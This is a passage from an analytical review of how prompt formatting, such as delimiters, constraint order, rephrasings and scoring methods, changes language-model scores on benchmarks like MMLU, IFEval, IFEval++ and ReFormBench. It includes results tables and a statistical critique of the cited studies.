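One or two delimiters sometimes cause most of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65.0% with a question mark between examples and between 79.0% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 delimiters. GPT-4o's scores on MMLU ranged from 33.0% to 78.6%, but without the question mark and the colon, its lowest score was 61.0%. Su and colleagues scored the open models using probabilities that GPT-4o's interface didn't supply, so they had GPT-4o write a reply and used a text pattern to find the answer letter. A correct reply in an unexpected form could therefore count as wrong.

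In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results for the three small models, Qwen leads under 25 delimiters and Gemma under the other five, which include the line break. Llama-3.1-8B never leads when all three use the same delimiter. It can come first only if each model gets a different one, which would not be a fair test. These results support a narrower conclusion than Su and colleagues' claim that a change of delimiter can put any model in the lead.

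To look for a cause, Su and colleagues had models find an entry in a small dictionary within the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They then compared the line break with the space using feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and records how the output changes. Relative to the other entries, the entry the model needed scored 25% higher with the line break than with the space. They conclude that a good delimiter steers the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt. This fits the drop in accuracy, but it comes from one model on one artificial task and doesn't explain why the line break helps. A plausible reason is that the model is more familiar with the line break, which was by far the most common of the delimiters they counted in a public training dataset.

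Their suggested remedy is to name the delimiter in the prompt, with a line stating that the examples are "separated by" a given character. This raised average accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark they tried, by between 1.5 and 27.9 points. However, the gap between the best and worst delimiter narrowed in only five combinations and widened in the other four. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the average rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, while the gap grew from 29 to 46 points. Naming the delimiter therefore improves accuracy but does not reliably remove the effect of format from a benchmark.

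Su and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, with randomly varied delimiters and saw no consistent benefit over ordinary fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's MMLU scores already lay between 57.0% and 58.1% across all 30 delimiters. Su and colleagues don't report its scores before fine-tuning, so the cause of this stability is unknown, but the result shows that large delimiter effects aren't inevitable, even in a small model.

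For instruction following, these results mainly show that a harmless-looking layout can change scores and rankings. The size of the effect may be different, since IFEval's prompts contain no solved examples and therefore no delimiters between them. The tasks also differ. A small shift in probability can change the answer letter in a multiple-choice test, and with it the score for that question, whereas a model told to avoid commas must do so throughout a reply of perhaps 300 words. Nobody can predict from MMLU whether a change of layout would make that easier or harder.

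### The order of constraints

In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested how the order of constraints affects instruction following. They gave each of 200 tasks ten different combinations of seven constraints, drawn from IFEval's 25 types, and arranged each combination in 12 orders. They scored the responses to the resulting 24,000 prompts with IFEval's own checker. The constraints were independent of one another, so changing their order didn't change what the prompt required.

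Earlier work had ranked constraints by the researchers' own idea of difficulty. Zeng and colleagues instead measured how often models satisfied each type and treated the types with the lowest accuracy as the hardest. They described each order with an index that compares it, pair by pair, with an order running from hardest to easiest. For $n$ constraints,

$$\text{CDDI} = \frac{N_{\text{con}} - N_{\text{dis}}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

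where $N_{\text{con}}$ is the number of pairs in the same order as in the hardest-first list and $N_{\text{dis}}$ is the number in the opposite order. The index is 1 for hardest first and −1 for easiest first. With four constraints, for example, swapping only the two hardest leaves five pairs in order and reverses one, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

In one test, the team gave the model the task and all seven constraints in a single message. In the other, the team gave it the task first and then the constraints over several turns, and the checker scored only the last reply. These are the percentages of constraints that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct satisfied.

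| Constraint type | Single message, easiest first | Single message, hardest first | Several turns, easiest first | Several turns, hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 53.3 | 61.0 | 44.5 | 70.7 |
| Length | 27.5 | 30.0 | 62.6 | 44.1 |
| Language of the reply | 28.2 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| No commas | 23.3 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 69.6 |
| Format (title, bullets, JSON) | 71.1 | 78.0 | 21.6 | 81.4 |
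| Keywords | 68.6 | 77.2 | 57.8 | 85.1 |
| Capital or small letters | 49.6 | 59.2 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Closing phrase or quotation marks | 62.9 | 57.4 | 10.8 | 72.6 |
| Postscript or placeholders | 81.2 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 87.2 |

In a single message, putting the hardest constraints first raised compliance by 7.7 points. Chance differences between orders are unlikely to explain this, because scores stayed between 55.5% and 56.9% when Zeng and colleagues tried three sets of orders with the same index value. The gain was about five points for Qwen2.5-7B, and LLaMA3-70B did clearly better with the hardest constraints first once there were nine constraints. Even in the better order, LLaMA3-8B met all seven constraints in only 3.5% of prompts, compared with about 2% in the worse one.

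Difficulty may not be the real cause. The two types that scored lower with the hardest constraints first, closing phrases and postscripts, are among the easier ones, so that order tends to put them near the end. The two types that gained most, language and commas, are harder and move towards the beginning. Roughly the same pattern would appear if models simply followed early constraints better and hard constraints had more room to improve. However, Zeng and colleagues found that with the constraints in mixed order, each position had about the same influence on the reply, which counts against this explanation. Testing a single constraint in all seven positions, while leaving the rest alone, would help settle the question.

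When the constraints were spread over several turns, the advantage of putting the hardest first grew to 26 points, but the gains came largely from the easier types, which tend to arrive in later turns. Length, which tends to arrive early, lost 18.5 points. A model that has just been asked for a postscript will probably include one, but it may forget or override a word limit set five turns earlier. Remembering earlier conditions is arguably part of following instructions in a conversation, so not all of this difference should be treated as measurement error. The single-message result is a better example of construct-irrelevant variance, because the model receives every requirement at once.

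Zeng and colleagues also estimated how strongly each constraint influenced LLaMA3-8B's replies, using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. Overall, the constraints had the most influence when the hardest came first, except for closing phrases and postscripts, which is consistent with their lower compliance. The analysis covered 200 prompts for each of three orders and shows a correlation rather than a cause.

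IFEval attaches only one to three constraints to a prompt. The order effect could well be smaller with so few to rearrange, but these experiments used seven or nine constraints and can't confirm it.

### Separating the task from its constraints

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* reports a much smaller effect. Rewriting IFEval's prompts in a tidier layout changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by less than one point, with no overall benefit. One original prompt mentions a planned trip to Japan, asks for an itinerary in a Shakespearean style and forbids commas. The rewritten version states the task in one sentence and forbids commas on a separate line that begins with a hyphen.

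On the rewritten prompts, the experiments also directly tested punctuation by comparing plain constraints with constraints inside asterisks or quotation marks. Each score below is the average of prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | No marks (%) | Asterisks (%) | Quotation marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.3 | 61.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.9 | 61.7 | 61.5 |
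| Qwen-2.5-7B | 72.4 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 78.7 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.6 | 79.7 | 78.5 |

This is the closest equivalent to the delimiter study on an instruction-following benchmark, and the effects are far smaller than most of those on MMLU. The largest is a drop of 5.3 points, for the smallest model. Most of the others are between one and three points, and with 541 prompts they could be partly due to chance. The Qwen models did worse with both kinds of mark at all three sizes, while asterisks slightly helped the larger Llama model. The direction seems to depend on the model family, as it did with FormatSpread's layouts. Only two kinds of mark were tested, compared with 30 delimiters, and a wider search would probably find a worse one.

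Another test used four templates. Two put the task before the constraints and two put it after, and one template of each kind added a sentence telling the model to follow the instructions. The average score across the templates was close to the score with the main prompt. This is weak evidence that ordinary models are insensitive to layout, because the tested model was under activation steering, a technique that alters a model's internal values as it writes. The steering strengthened the influence of the constraints, which could make their position matter less. The average can also hide differences between the templates.

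### Why equivalent prompts produce different outputs

A benchmark detects an effect of layout only when the model's answer changes. Qin and colleagues looked for effects that leave the answer the same. They split the model's score for the correct option into contributions from groups of words, and call these contributions interactions. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. Suppose that "green" alone raises a score by 0.2, "hand" alone raises it by 0.1 and the two together raise it by 1.5. The interaction between them is then 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.2.

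They applied this to multiple-choice questions, making small changes to the template such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the template changed, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In the individual cases they examined, 60% to 80% of the important interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model gave the same answer. A stable score therefore does not prove that the model processed both prompts in the same way. Larger and fine-tuned models were less sensitive mainly because interactions among a few words became steadier, while those among many words remained unstable.

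Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for a prompt at each of its layers. They tested eleven models with up to four billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning and $\Delta h$ is the difference between them, a linear approximation gives

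$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert .$$

The left side is the change in the log probability of the next token $y$, which here is the correct answer. The first factor on the right is how strongly that probability responds to a small change in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two prompts. If their product is close to zero, the two prompts must give the correct answer almost the same probability.

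In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the product also tended to rise. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison instead moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models don't cluster prompts with the same meaning, so the outputs need not match.

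The argument has some gaps. A high upper limit allows a large change in the output but doesn't produce one, and a linear approximation is least reliable when the distance is large. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's vectors to a standard length but apparently not the language models'. Hidden states often get longer in later layers anyway, which would inflate the distance. Their best evidence for a causal link comes from forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity. This is expected, since it removes much of the difference between the prompts from that layer on.

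Their comparison of different edits is more useful to someone designing a test. Changing the order of words in a template moved the hidden states further than replacing a word with a synonym. On open-ended requests, typing errors moved them most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases. A test that only paraphrases its prompts may therefore miss some of the changes that affect a model most.

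Liu and Chu also compared how much the template and the question contributed to variation in logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens). They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset and found that the template accounted for more of the variation in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models. The template doesn't necessarily affect accuracy more than the question does, because accuracy changes only when a template favours one option over another. If a template adds three points to the logits of A, B, C and D alike, the model still picks the same letter.

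## Benchmarks that turn each test item into a family of related prompts

A model can get nearly the same average score on a paraphrased benchmark as on the original even if it passes different items. A stricter test groups several versions of each prompt and counts how often a model passes all of them. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a test, IFEval++, by expanding each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a family of ten. They call the versions "cousin prompts" because the prompts in a family are closely related but don't always ask for the same thing.

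### How IFEval++ builds its families

The idea came from a pilot on word limits. Dong and colleagues turned 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit into templates. They filled the templates with three relations ("at least", "at most" and "around") and 76 numbers, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, which made 10,944 prompts. The results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose and fell as the number changed, most of all with "around". Even a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail. Any reply of up to 600 words satisfies both limits, so the new number must have led the model to write a longer reply.

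For the full benchmark, a language model produced cousins in three ways. One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post about getting a good night's sleep, with at least 400 words. Its cousins include these:

- **Rephrasing:** the prompt asks for a "blog-style article" on the best strategies for sleep and says that the post should be at least 400 words long.
- **Added distractor:** the original prompt stays as it was, with an extra request for plain text and a single blank line between paragraphs. The checker ignores the extra request and tests only the word count.
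- **Changed constraint or task:** the post must now have around 450 words, and the checker's settings change to match. If a constraint has nothing to adjust, as with "answer in JSON", the task changes instead.

Each family has the original prompt and three cousin prompts of each type, after an automated check for faulty prompts. The team tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, with reasoning turned on where available. They scored responses with IFEval's prompt-level strict metric and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This removes deliberate randomness, so differences within a family should come from the prompts.

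### reliable@k and its built-in fall

The main score, reliable@k, is the share of families in which a model passes all $k$ prompts. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when the model passes prompt $j$ of family $i$ and 0 when it fails, then for $N$ families

$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k} y_{ij}.$$

One failure makes the whole product zero. With $k = 1$ the score is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts.

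GPT-5 had the best result of the 46 models, but its score fell from 95.9% accuracy on IFEval to 78.4% at reliable@10. Dong and colleagues report relative declines, so they list this 17.5-point drop as 18.3%. The largest relative decline was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Much of this fall occurs because the score requires a model to pass all ten prompts in a family. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently with a probability of 95.9%, it would pass all ten in only $0.959^{10}$, or 65.8%, of families. The middle column below gives the same calculation for other models.

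| Model | Accuracy on original prompts (%) | All ten passed, if independent (%) | reliable@10 (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 65.8 | 78.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 43.9 | 71.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-3-IT-27B | 84.3 | 18.1 | 61.6 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 0.8 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 0.4 | 22.2 | 61.8 |

All five models scored higher than they would if their failures were independent across prompts, which means that the failures cluster in certain families. GPT-5's score corresponds to 117 families with at least one failure and 424 with none. If GPT-5 always passed three quarters of the families and passed each prompt in the remaining quarter 83.6% of the time, its accuracy would be 95.9% and it would pass all ten prompts in about 79% of families, which is close to its actual score.

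A model that passes only 58% of prompts would lose over 99% of its score if its failures were scattered at random, so Qwen3-0.6B's 61.8% fall doesn't show that it is unusually sensitive to small prompt changes. In a separate test with rephrasings only, scores kept falling until $k$ reached about 16, so a reliable@10 result can't be compared with a reliable@4 result.

Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times at a higher randomness setting and counted how often a model passed all ten runs. Llama-3.3-70B did so on 85.6% of prompts and Qwen2.5-7B on 53.0%, compared with 71.0% and 34.8% on the ten cousins. Requiring a pass on all ten runs therefore lowers Qwen2.5-7B's score by 20 points even when the prompt never changes, about half of its 38-point fall on IFEval++. The two tests used different randomness settings, so one can't simply subtract one fall from the other. But a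 model that only just satisfies a constraint may fail after any disturbance, such as a new wording or a different random choice early in the reply.

Reliable@10 adds information about how models compare. Gemma-3-IT-27B ranks 17th among the 26 open models by accuracy but 7th by reliable@10. Its failures are concentrated in fewer families, so it has more families with no failures than expected from its accuracy. Its exact reliable@10 rank could easily change, because second and seventh place are only 1.8 points apart, or ten families out of 541.

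Results by type of constraint show the same effect. Dong and colleagues compare accuracy, which seems to be the average over all ten prompts, with reliable@10 for each of the 25 types in a sample of six models. The score fell most for replies in capital letters, from 79.7% to 38.7%, and least for titles, from 99.1% to 96.0%. Prompts asking for JSON passed more often than prompts with word limits (92.5% against 89.7%) but had a lower reliable@10 (56.8% against 63.3%). The JSON failures must have been spread across a larger share of families, many of which failed because of a single prompt. However, the percentages imply only 17 JSON families, so a few unusual cousin prompts could produce this difference.

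### An earlier measure of the worst prompt

Because a fail counts as 0 and a pass as 1, the product in reliable@k equals the lowest score in each family. Cao, Cai and colleagues had already proposed reporting the lowest score for open-ended requests with graded results in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a small version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied user requests, and checked and corrected them by hand. A judge model estimated the probability that each reply was better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The table shows these probabilities, or win rates, averaged over all requests. "Worst" and "best" refer to the lowest and highest of the eleven results for each request.

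| Model | Original wording (%) | Average of eleven (%) | Worst (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-it | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

Cao and colleagues emphasise the 45-point gap between Llama-2-70B's best and worst results. However, the model's average over all wordings is only three points below its score on the original wording, and for ChatGPT and the larger Gemma model the average is higher than the original score. Paraphrasing therefore changed the average only modestly, although results on single requests varied widely.

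Some of that variation would appear even if wording had no effect. Suppose a model wins 30% of comparisons whatever the wording, and each comparison is a clear win or loss. With eleven attempts per request, the best result would be a win for 98% of requests, and the worst would be a win for almost none. The judge in this study gives probabilities, which are less extreme than wins and losses, so chance would produce a smaller gap.

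The wording that gave the worst result was rarely the same from one model to another. The Llama models all shared the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and all seven models did for almost none. The models also agreed only weakly on the full ranking of wordings, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A tester therefore can't fix the problem by deleting the bad paraphrases, because they differ from model to model. Random variation in the replies would also reduce agreement, so the true overlap may be somewhat higher.

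The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a win rate depends on the quality of a whole reply rather than on one constraint. The study is mainly useful for its method, which IFEval++ applies to requirements that a program can check.

### Rephrased prompts and changed tasks

Only the rephrased cousins are meant to leave the requirement unchanged. A model that meets a 400-word requirement but misses "around 450" has failed a different and probably harder instruction. A distractor adds another task, and handling several requests at once is part of what instruction-following tests try to measure. Failures on cousins with changed requirements or distractors are therefore evidence about instruction-following ability, whereas failures on rephrased prompts could be construct-irrelevant variance.

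Dong and colleagues report the three types separately at reliable@4, where a family consists of the original and its three cousins of one type.

| Model | Original only (%) | With rephrasings (%) | With distractors (%) | With changed constraints or tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
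| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 |

Rephrasing lowered scores the least for all four models. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 3.2 points, compared with about 12 for each of the other types. GPT-5 lost 5.5 points, but would have lost over 11 if its failures had been independent and occurred at its usual rate.

The effect on average accuracy must be smaller still. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 93.3% on reliable@2, which requires passing both the original and one rephrasing, so 2.6% of families passed in the original wording but failed when reworded. Other families may have failed at first and passed when reworded, but reliable@k doesn't count them. If the two groups were equal in size, GPT-5 would also score 95.9% on a benchmark made only of rephrased prompts. This fits the small changes in overall score that other researchers found when they paraphrased IFEval.

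### Why rewording did more harm in WISE

In WISE, some rewordings of an exact word-count instruction lowered average compliance by 20 or 30 points. Zhan and colleagues describe their comparison as narrower than IFEval++'s, because only the sentence stating the constraint changes. That makes the cause clearer, but it doesn't explain why the effect is so much bigger than in IFEval++.

One possible reason is that IFEval is too easy for strong models. A model that easily satisfies a constraint can get slightly worse at it and still pass. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures, allow a rough comparison of drops from different starting scores. In WISE, the wording "Avoid using any number of words other than N" cut average compliance from 49.5% to 28.9%, a drop of 0.88 in log-odds. The same drop would take GPT-5 from 95.9% to 90.7% on IFEval. A harmful wording could therefore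 look mild because the model started near 100%.

That can't be the full explanation, because rephrasing didn't lower weak models' scores much either. The same shift would lower Qwen3-0.6B from 58.0% to about 36%, but its reliable@2 with a rephrasing was 47.5%. Its accuracy on the rephrased prompts must be at least that high, because a family passes only if its rephrasing does. Rephrasing therefore lowered its accuracy by at most 10.5 points. For the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, which started at 61.6%, the drop was at most 8.6 points.

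IFEval's looser requirements could also contribute. When Zhan and colleagues accepted any length from 8 to 12 words, the "avoid" form lowered the score by 8.8 points instead of about 20. On the log-odds scale, though, that is a shift of 0.71, not far below 0.88. This suggests that the looser target reduced the loss mainly by raising the starting score, but the two figures come from different sets of models, so they aren't precise enough to rule out an effect of difficulty.

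The type of rewording probably matters most. In WISE, compliance rose by 0.7 points with one sentence and fell by as much as 30.5 with others, and the sentences that kept the phrase "exactly N words" lowered it least. The published example of an IFEval++ rephrasing similarly keeps "at least 400 words" and changes the text around it.

The starting point also matters. WISE compares every sentence with the plain instruction, which was nearly the best of its wordings, so almost any change could only lower the score. IFEval's original prompts have no such advantage, and a rephrasing may well be clearer than the original. Testing WISE's sentences in IFEval's prompts, and ordinary paraphrases in WISE, would separate these explanations. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary rephrasing changes average scores only slightly, while stating a constraint awkwardly can change them a lot.

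### Training, reasoning and repeated attempts

Dong and colleagues tried several ways to raise reliable@10, including training Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,600 further cousin prompts, paired with replies from Llama-3.3-70B that had passed the checker. The model's score rose from 34.8% to over 45%. Training for the same number of steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, lowered the score slightly.

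The team conclude that closely related examples help more than a large amount of general data. However, they drew their training prompts from the same 541 IFEval prompts as the test and removed only exact duplicates. The model could therefore still practise a slightly reworded version of the sleep article, like Messick's performer who has already practised the sight-reading piece. The result shows that training can make a model steadier on familiar tasks, but testing whether it follows instructions more reliably in general would require families built from new tasks.

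More reasoning before the answer usually helped. Of four models with adjustable reasoning, GPT-5-mini gained the most, while Qwen3-32B got worse. Llama-3.3-70B has no reasoning mode but had the highest score of any open model, so reasoning isn't necessary for a good result.

System prompts also changed scores, even when the user's request stayed the same. Describing a persona for the model to serve, such as a finance manager interested in inventory accounting, lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. Calling the model highly skilled at following instructions didn't raise it.

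The largest gains came from rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies and a program picks one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B's 71.0%, and the gains levelled off at about twelve attempts. This comparison favours the Qwen models because Llama had only one attempt. If a model passes each attempt 80% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will pass 99.2% of the time, and the chance of success on ten prompts in a row rises from 11% to 92%, although each single reply is as unreliable as before. The method is useful when an application can automatically recognise a correct reply, for example by checking word counts or JSON, but the resulting score measures the model and the program together.

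An alternative is to predict which prompts will fail and reword them in advance. Dong and colleagues tested ways of predicting failure on two Qwen models, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored 0.55 and 0.52, and a measure of how familiar the prompt's text was to the model did no better. A simple classifier trained on the models' hidden states reached 0.76 on both. In earlier work, Cao and colleagues could not identify the worst prompts from either familiarity or hidden states. Most of the existing methods they tried for improving the worst result had little effect, although one based on voting made results more stable.

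### Families that change the mix of constraints

*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires success across a whole family, but its prompts differ in which constraints they combine. Each model first answers 910 questions with no formatting instructions, which shows what it does by default. The benchmark then adds three formatting constraints to the same questions, in 5,000 combinations, and focuses on constraints that oppose the default.

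Suppose a model normally answers a question with a bullet list and no headings. Two prompts forbid bullet points and require headings, but the first also forbids a closing offer of help and the second has a different third constraint. If the model leaves out the bullets both times but omits the headings for the second prompt, it passes on bullets and fails on headings. It also fails on the pair, even though it satisfied both constraints for the first prompt.

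The main score averages the success rates for single constraints, pairs and groups of three. It ranged from 34.0% to 64.7% across ten recent models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had the highest rate at each level, with 80.2% for single constraints, 63.9% for pairs and 50.0% for groups of three. If it met each constraint independently 80.2% of the time, it would meet both constraints in a pair 64% of the time and all three in a group 52% of the time. The actual drop is only slightly larger, though the close match may be partly coincidence because the three levels cover different sets of constraints.

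The scores are also low by design, because Gao and colleagues discarded the combinations on which the ten models did best. Since each model has its own defaults, the score covers different constraints for different models. Qwen3.6-27B scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (47.8% against 44.8%) but satisfied all three constraints in slightly fewer prompts (65.5% against 66.4%).

ReFormBench tests whether a model can keep to a requirement when the other requirements change. Even the required number or names of headings can differ between prompts. Its low scores are therefore not evidence that wording distorts instruction-following results. In IFEval++, only the rephrased prompts provide such evidence, and the calculation is valid only if each one asks for the same thing as the original.

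## Studies that rescore the same responses: how much of the effect comes from the checker

In the experiments so far, a checker determined which responses counted as failures. If a new prompt wording leads a model to give the same answer in a form the checker doesn't recognise, the score falls even though the answer is just as good. A tester can measure this effect by rescoring the same responses with a different checker and seeing whether the differences between prompts shrink.

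Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared scoring methods in this way and concluded that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research comes from the scoring. They blame two common methods. Rigid answer matching looks for the correct answer in one expected form. Log-likelihood scoring ignores the written reply and checks which of the possible answers the model rates most probable. Their evidence comes from question answering, where only the content of the answer matters, whereas instruction-following tests often measure the form of the reply.

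### Scoring answers with a judge model

Hua and colleagues tested seven models: four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, plus GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three free-form, with 12 prompt templates for each. One multiple-choice template labels the options A to D and specifies the reply format "I have chosen option [choice]". Another numbers the options 1 to 4 and ends with just "Response:".

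They scored the multiple-choice benchmarks by log-likelihood, which they could do only for the four open models. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, they used word overlap, which gives "Fifty years" half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". For MATH, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, had no rule-based scoring. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the replies on all six benchmarks. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and asked whether the two answers matched.

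On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

The ranking of the models also became more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The last column is based on human grading and shows how often one model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

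| Benchmark | Rule-based or log-likelihood scoring | Judge model, same models | Judge model, all seven models | Questions with the same result under all templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – | 66 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 | 88 |

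In a fair comparison, which uses the same models under both methods, ARC-Challenge improves greatly, but GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, reaches only 0.50. The commercial models probably account for much of the higher figures for all seven models, because they are easy to tell apart from the small ones under any template.

Two numbers in the paper conflict with its other figures. According to the text, Gemma-2's accuracy still varied by 0.17 under the judge, which is impossible with a standard deviation of 0.005. For $n$ scores with standard deviation $s$, the largest possible range is $s\sqrt{2n}$, which here is $0.005 \times \sqrt{24}$, or about 0.024. The intended figure may have been 0.017. The text also gives the original rank correlation for NarrativeQA as 0.40, but the table gives 0.59. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of the results.

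A more serious limitation is that the multiple-choice comparison doesn't rescore the same responses. Log-likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities for the options, while the judge scores a written reply. If a template requires the reply to begin with "I have chosen option", the probability of "A" as the next token may be a poor guide to the option the model would choose after writing that phrase. The results are good evidence against using log-likelihood scoring to compare templates, but they don't show how many correct replies a rule-based checker would have rejected.

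Only NarrativeQA and MATH test that. The judge made the rankings much more consistent on NarrativeQA but made almost no difference on MATH, where the program could already recognise equivalent answers. A program that accepts every correct form of the answer therefore gives scores as stable as a judge model's.

The scoring method may also explain part of the largest format effects in earlier research, because FormatSpread and the delimiter study mostly relied on model probabilities. When Hua and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the same generation as FormatSpread's LLaMA-2 models, scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.9%. However, they didn't rescore either of the earlier studies.

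### Changes on individual questions

To check the judge, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, correctness was the same under every template for 73% of questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but correctness changed at least once for the other 27%. The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Some may be grading errors, especially on NarrativeQA, where the graders agreed least.

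As in IFEval++, such changes can largely cancel out in the average. A better checker removes false failures, but the effect of the prompt still varies somewhat from item to item even when people grade the responses.

### Replies that end before the answer

Sometimes the correct answer is missing from the reply. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with several versions of the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% under four of them, and prompt-related differences accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it broke off partway.

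Messing excluded the fifth version because it didn't specify the same answer format as the others. Counting its incomplete replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Almost all of that increase would have come from one missing instruction and a limit on reply length, so it would be a poor measure of the models' subject knowledge.

If a response hits the output limit before the model writes its answer, a judge model can't correct the error, and the tester has to rerun the prompt with a higher limit. The same problem may explain the very short Gemini replies in WISE.

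### Lenient scoring when the form is the requirement

For multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues told the judge to ignore any explanation and consider only the final answer. That makes sense for a science question, but not for a request to answer in exactly eight words. There the explanation counts towards the limit, and a judge that ignores it will pass replies that are too long.

IFEval's strict and loose scores involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Suppose the limit "fewer than 20 words" is worded in two ways, a model writes 100 replies to each, and wording B makes it add an introductory line more often.

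| Length of the reply | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 words as written | 80 | 60 |
| Under 20 words only without the first line | 5 | 25 |
| Too long either way | 15 | 15 |

Strict scoring gives 80% for wording A and 60% for wording B, a wording effect of 20 points. Loose scoring gives 85% for both, which hides the effect even though wording B still produces 20 more replies that are too long. If the constraint were instead a required postscript, and some replies put it in bold, loose scoring would be right and strict scoring would exaggerate the effect of wording.

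A smaller gap between prompts does not prove that a checker is better, because a checker that passed every reply would show no gap at all. To find out which score is right, researchers have to decide what the constraint allows and then compare the checker's results with the judgments of people applying the same rule.

In WISE, the checker matters much less for word counts than for JSON. Unwanted introductions were rare in the word-count replies, and a sentence's word count is the same whether the checker is strict or lenient. More flexible matching would barely change the losses of 20 or 30 points, so Hua and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for them.

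In the JSON test, a checker that removed the code-block markers would probably raise the two Claude models' scores well above zero and eliminate most of GPT-4o mini's 48-point gain under the "avoid" form. Whether this would correct the scores depends on how the reply is used. A person reading it in a chat window would hardly notice the markers, but a program that expects pure JSON would fail to read it.

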